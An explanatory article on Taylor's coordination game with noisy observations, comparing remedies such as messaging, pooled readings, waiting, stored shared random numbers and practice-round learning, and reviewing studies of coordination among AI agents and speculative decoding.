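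One commenter asked whether Taylor had reinvented correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a randomly drawn recommendation, and no player gains by being the only one to deviate. If the players know the payoffs of a common-payoff game exactly, such recommendations can't improve on the best joint action, because an average over joint actions is never better than the best of them. Taylor's players gain from the shared random number R because they must choose a single plan that covers every value of u, and each observes u with a separate error.

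## Other remedies, and what they mean for AI agents

A designer may not need a shared random number, because real systems can often relax the rules of Taylor's game. The simplest alternatives have these worst-case losses when the noise width ε is 0.1:

| Plan | Rule of the game that it changes | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each player uses a threshold at 1 | None | 0.503 |
| Both always choose X | None | 1 |
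| Player 1 decides and tells player 2 | No talking after the observations | 0.0125 |
| Both use the average of their observations | No talking after the observations | 0.0074 |
| Taylor's ramp with a shared random number | No common source of chance | 0.15 |

A fixed default needs no equipment, and its loss depends only on the range of u. If u always lies between 0.9 and 1.1, players who always choose X lose at most 0.1.

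Using the default only in doubtful cases doesn't help, because it just moves the threshold. For example, players might choose Y only if they observe more than 1.2.

If one player can send a message after seeing its observation, a single bit is enough to coordinate them. Player 1 picks an action and announces it, and player 2 takes the same action. They lose only what a lone player with the same instrument would lose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, recommends this arrangement for agents with identical goals, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to disobey. The arrangement requires a working channel and enough time to use it. A deadline can also bring back Lamport's problem, because player 2 must decide whether a message has arrived, and the message may be arriving at that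 moment.

Pooling takes two messages, one in each direction, but makes better use of the instruments. Each player averages the two observations and compares the result with 1. If each message picks up a separate error of up to 0.001, the players still mismatch only about 0.3% of the time at the tie point. This is because their averages share almost all of their error, which usually puts both players on the same side of the threshold, much as a shared random number would.

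### Waiting until the choice is clear

Computer designers rely on waiting. Before each instruction, a computer checks whether an outside device has raised a voltage, called a flag, to signal that it needs service. The device doesn't follow the computer's clock, so the computer may read the flag while it is halfway up. The arbiter circuit must still settle on "up" or "down", though either would do because serving the device one instruction later is harmless.

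The chance of remaining undecided falls exponentially with time, so a short wait is enough. If the chance halves every nanosecond, it is about one in a thousand after 10 nanoseconds and about one in a billion after 30. Lamport also describes a design without a deadline, in which the computer starts its next instruction only once the arbiter has settled. The average delay would be short, but a faulty part that lost a single signal would hang the machine. Most computers instead start each instruction on a clock pulse.

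For Taylor's players, waiting means taking more readings until one action is clearly better. Without a deadline, they can make mismatches rare, but the time they need grows without limit as u approaches 1. Waiting is worthwhile if delay does little harm. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can slow down so that he always stops before hitting it, then take as long as he likes to choose a side. But if the players must act at the same moment, they also have to agree on when the choice has become clear, and their separate readings can lead them to disagree.

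### Random numbers stored in advance

Agents that can't communicate or watch a common signal can still share randomness if they prepared it earlier. The 2018 forum post *Cached correlated randomization* proposes this for an agent that expects to be copied. The agent generates a long list of random numbers and stores it in memory, so every later copy has the same list.

The post illustrates the idea with Taylor's summary of a game that Wichardt proposed in 2008. Alice has two copies, which run the same program and can't communicate. Each goes to one of two coffee shops, and Alice gets 5 if they meet. Bob wants to intercept them, and if he goes to the shop where they meet, Alice loses 1. Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's.

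If both copies always go to the first shop, Bob goes there too, and Alice gets 4. She would then do better by sending both to the second shop, but Bob would follow. If the copies toss separate coins, Bob can't predict where they will go, but they meet only half the time. Alice then expects 2.5 from meeting and loses 0.25 to Bob, which leaves 2.25. No pair of plans is stable, because whatever Bob plans, Alice does best by sending both copies to one fixed shop, and Bob's best reply is to go there too.

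With a stored coin toss, the copies always meet and Bob finds them half the time, so Alice's expected payoff is 4.5 whatever Bob does. If Bob also picks a shop at random, neither side can gain by changing its plan.

In Taylor's game, a stored number can serve as R, since R may be drawn at any time as long as u doesn't depend on it. The copies must still use the same entry for the same decision, so they need a common way to number their decisions. In Wichardt's game, they must also keep the list secret from Bob. A commenter on the post suggested replacing the stored list with a pseudo-random calculation that a person can do mentally, starting from the date. Two people who know the method would get the same digits, but so would an opponent who knew it.

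The post presents stored numbers as a small change to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have been best to adopt in advance. According to the post, the change may not matter much because the theory never specified how to deal with other players.

### From individual to group rationality

In *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, Taylor described a valley of bad policies. The valley exists because, as the payoffs change, the best joint policy jumps from X to Y at the tie point. She had shown in earlier work on a single forgetful player that each action in the best overall policy passes a test of individual rationality. She wanted a converse, a test that players could apply to their own choices to guarantee a good result for the group.

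The usual test, that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, is too weak. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, describe two self-driving taxis that earn 1 if they serve the same place and 0 otherwise. This is Taylor's game at the tie point. If each taxi tosses a fair coin, neither can improve the result alone, because it will match the other taxi half the time whatever it does. Tossing coins therefore passes the test, even though it is the worst policy that both taxis could follow.

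Emmons and colleagues prove that if interchangeable players all follow one policy, and no small change to that shared policy would raise their payoff, then no player can gain by deviating alone, even by a large change. Testing small changes to the shared policy is therefore stricter than the usual test, which considers only deviations by one player. The coin tosses fail the stricter test, but some mediocre plans still pass it. At u = 1.5, players who always choose X earn 1 instead of 1.5, but they would do worse if they all shifted slightly towards Y.

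Taylor had planned to model players who reason about each other with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what any program will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle. It answers at random where a fixed answer could make itself false. The players then randomize independently, so by Claim 1 they fail near a tie if their policies respond continuously to the payoffs. An oracle with correlated answers might help, but Taylor doubted it, because a theory that allows correlation doesn't ensure it.

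In August 2018, she published a procedure that replaces the oracle with practice rounds, which could be earlier games or simulations. Everyone starts with a random action. In each later round, a shared random number selects one player, and all the others repeat their last action. The selected player usually repeats too, but picks a new action at random with probability exp(−α × payoff). Here α (alpha) is a constant, and the payoff is how much more the group got in the last round than the lowest possible amount. Players therefore rarely abandon an arrangement with a high payoff.

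Suppose two players get 10 if both choose "high", 5 if both choose "low", and 0 if they differ. With α = 1, they leave "low" after about 300 rounds on average, but leave "high" only after about 44,000. Each time they leave, they are equally likely to settle next on "high" or "low". In the long run, they both choose "high" in about 99.3% of rounds.

Taylor proved that, in any common-payoff game, each joint action eventually appears with probability proportional to exp(α × payoff). With a large enough α, the players' long-run average payoff is as close as they like to the best possible. However, a large α makes them slow to reach this long-run behavior. In the example, doubling α to 2 raises the time needed to leave "low" to about 44,000 rounds. The players must also know the results of earlier rounds, which Taylor's original players don't.

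The procedure fails when the players' goals differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. If each player is more likely to switch when its own payoff is low, a player who cooperates alone gets the lowest payoff and soon defects too. The other player's payoff is high, so it rarely switches to cooperating. Both end up defecting, so Taylor concluded that the cooperative stage of her plan needed a different kind of solution.

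### Evidence from AI agents

A search of preprints in December 2026 found no test of Taylor's game on AI agents. Several studies share some of its assumptions, but none combines a near tie with separate errors and a shared random number.

Hammond and colleagues consider miscoordination the simplest kind of cooperation failure and expect it to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. Claim 1 supports only the part about better communication, which would solve Taylor's game. Better reasoning wouldn't, because the claim covers every pair of independent policies. Their report names cases where miscoordination would remain, such as split-second decisions and settings where communication is too slow, too costly or a threat to privacy.

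In one experiment on conflicting conventions, researchers trained one GPT-3.5 model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. These models are now old, and the pair failed because they had never agreed on a plan, whereas Taylor's players fail even after agreeing on one in advance.

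Newer experiments test whether language models can choose the same option without any agreement. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models lists of equally valuable options, such as five times of the week, and told them that they would score only if a partner chose the same one. The researchers compared the answers with those of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, on a scale where 1 is chance. Llama models scored 2.24 on the Amsterdam questions and 2.50 on the Nottingham ones, compared with 1.85 and 2.18 for people. But on the Nottingham questions, people did clearly better than models pooled from several families. More reasoning didn't help the models. One often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first item on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the order.

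Like Taylor's game, these tasks have a single move, a common payoff and a tie, but here all players see the same payoffs. The difficulty is finding the option that a partner will also find obvious, a problem Taylor's players could settle beforehand.

Copies of one model can match each other's choices more easily because they tend to reason alike. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in about 53,000 one-shot games and told each model that the other players were running the same model. On the paper's scale, 1 is the best joint result and 0 is the worst equilibrium in which all players follow the same policy. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. Most of the smaller, openly available models achieved only part of the possible gain, and several scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions.

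Teams did much worse. In a coordination game between two teams, two models tied for the best score, 0.13, with two actions per player, and one of them fell to −0.12 with three. The researchers left the two strongest models out of the team games because of cost. They showed every player the exact payoffs and used uneven numbers to make accidental ties less likely, so the results provide little evidence about behaviour near a tie point.

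Other studies use noise closer to Taylor's but differ in other ways. *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations* (2025) analyses threshold policies for agents with separate noisy observations, but it is a mathematical study of equilibria under a known prior. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), language models try to coordinate after someone has corrupted the public record of earlier choices. Errors in a public record can mislead everyone in the same way, unlike the errors in Taylor's game.

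In two studies, agents use random numbers, mostly for tasks where they must act differently. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) trained agents that all follow one policy. In the simplest task, two agents earn a reward only if they choose different actions. Each agent draws a random number and broadcasts it, and the agents take different roles according to how their numbers rank. These agents succeeded every time, while agents with deterministic policies succeeded about half the time. As in Taylor's repair, every agent sees the random numbers, but here the numbers lead the agents to act differently rather than alike.

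*Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (Wang, 2026) shows that private randomness can also help agents that need to differ. Twelve agents moved in both directions along three lanes, and two that met head-on could pass only if their moves didn't clash. When the two saw different surroundings, GPT-6.2 Astra agents got past each other in about a fifth of these meetings, and in about half when a tool let each agent roll its own weighted die. In Taylor's game, separate dice would not help at the tie point.

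Another of Wang's tests is more directly relevant to Taylor's repair. Wang asked GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other models to choose between two states at random, with a probability that they could work out from the situation. Without a source of randomness, the models always chose the more likely state. When a tool supplied a random number, they compared it with the probability and chose each state with roughly the right frequency. Taylor's ramp requires each player to make the same comparison. Wang's agents didn't share their numbers, but a designer who starts several copies of a model could write the same number into each copy's instructions.

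In Gumbel sampling, the word-guessing method of Daliri and colleagues, the small and the large language model share one random number between 0 and 1 for each possible word. Each model takes the negative logarithm of that number, divides it by its own probability for the word, and picks the word with the smallest result. Suppose the numbers for two words are 0.3 and 0.6. A model with probabilities 0.48 and 0.52 gets about 2.51 and 0.98, and one with probabilities 0.515 and 0.485 gets about 2.34 and 1.05. Both pick the second word, although the second model gives the first word a higher probability.

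The method's advantage over Holenstein's shared list can appear with as few as three words. If one model gives probability 1/2 to each of two words and the other gives 1/3 to each of three, Gumbel sampling makes them agree 2/3 of the time, the most possible even with communication, while the list makes them agree 7/12 of the time. In tests on text generation, Gumbel sampling predicted the large model's words nearly as well as the standard method, which lets the models exchange their probabilities. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) later extended the idea to several small models that guess at once, and *On the SPOT* (2026) extended it to diffusion language models.

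This is the closest practical analogue of Taylor's repair, since two parties with slightly different views use common random numbers to make the same choice. But a mismatch does much less harm here, because the large model's output is always final and a wrong guess by the small model wastes only some time. The two models also run in one system, which can easily give them the same numbers, while agents that work apart would have to store shared numbers before they separate.
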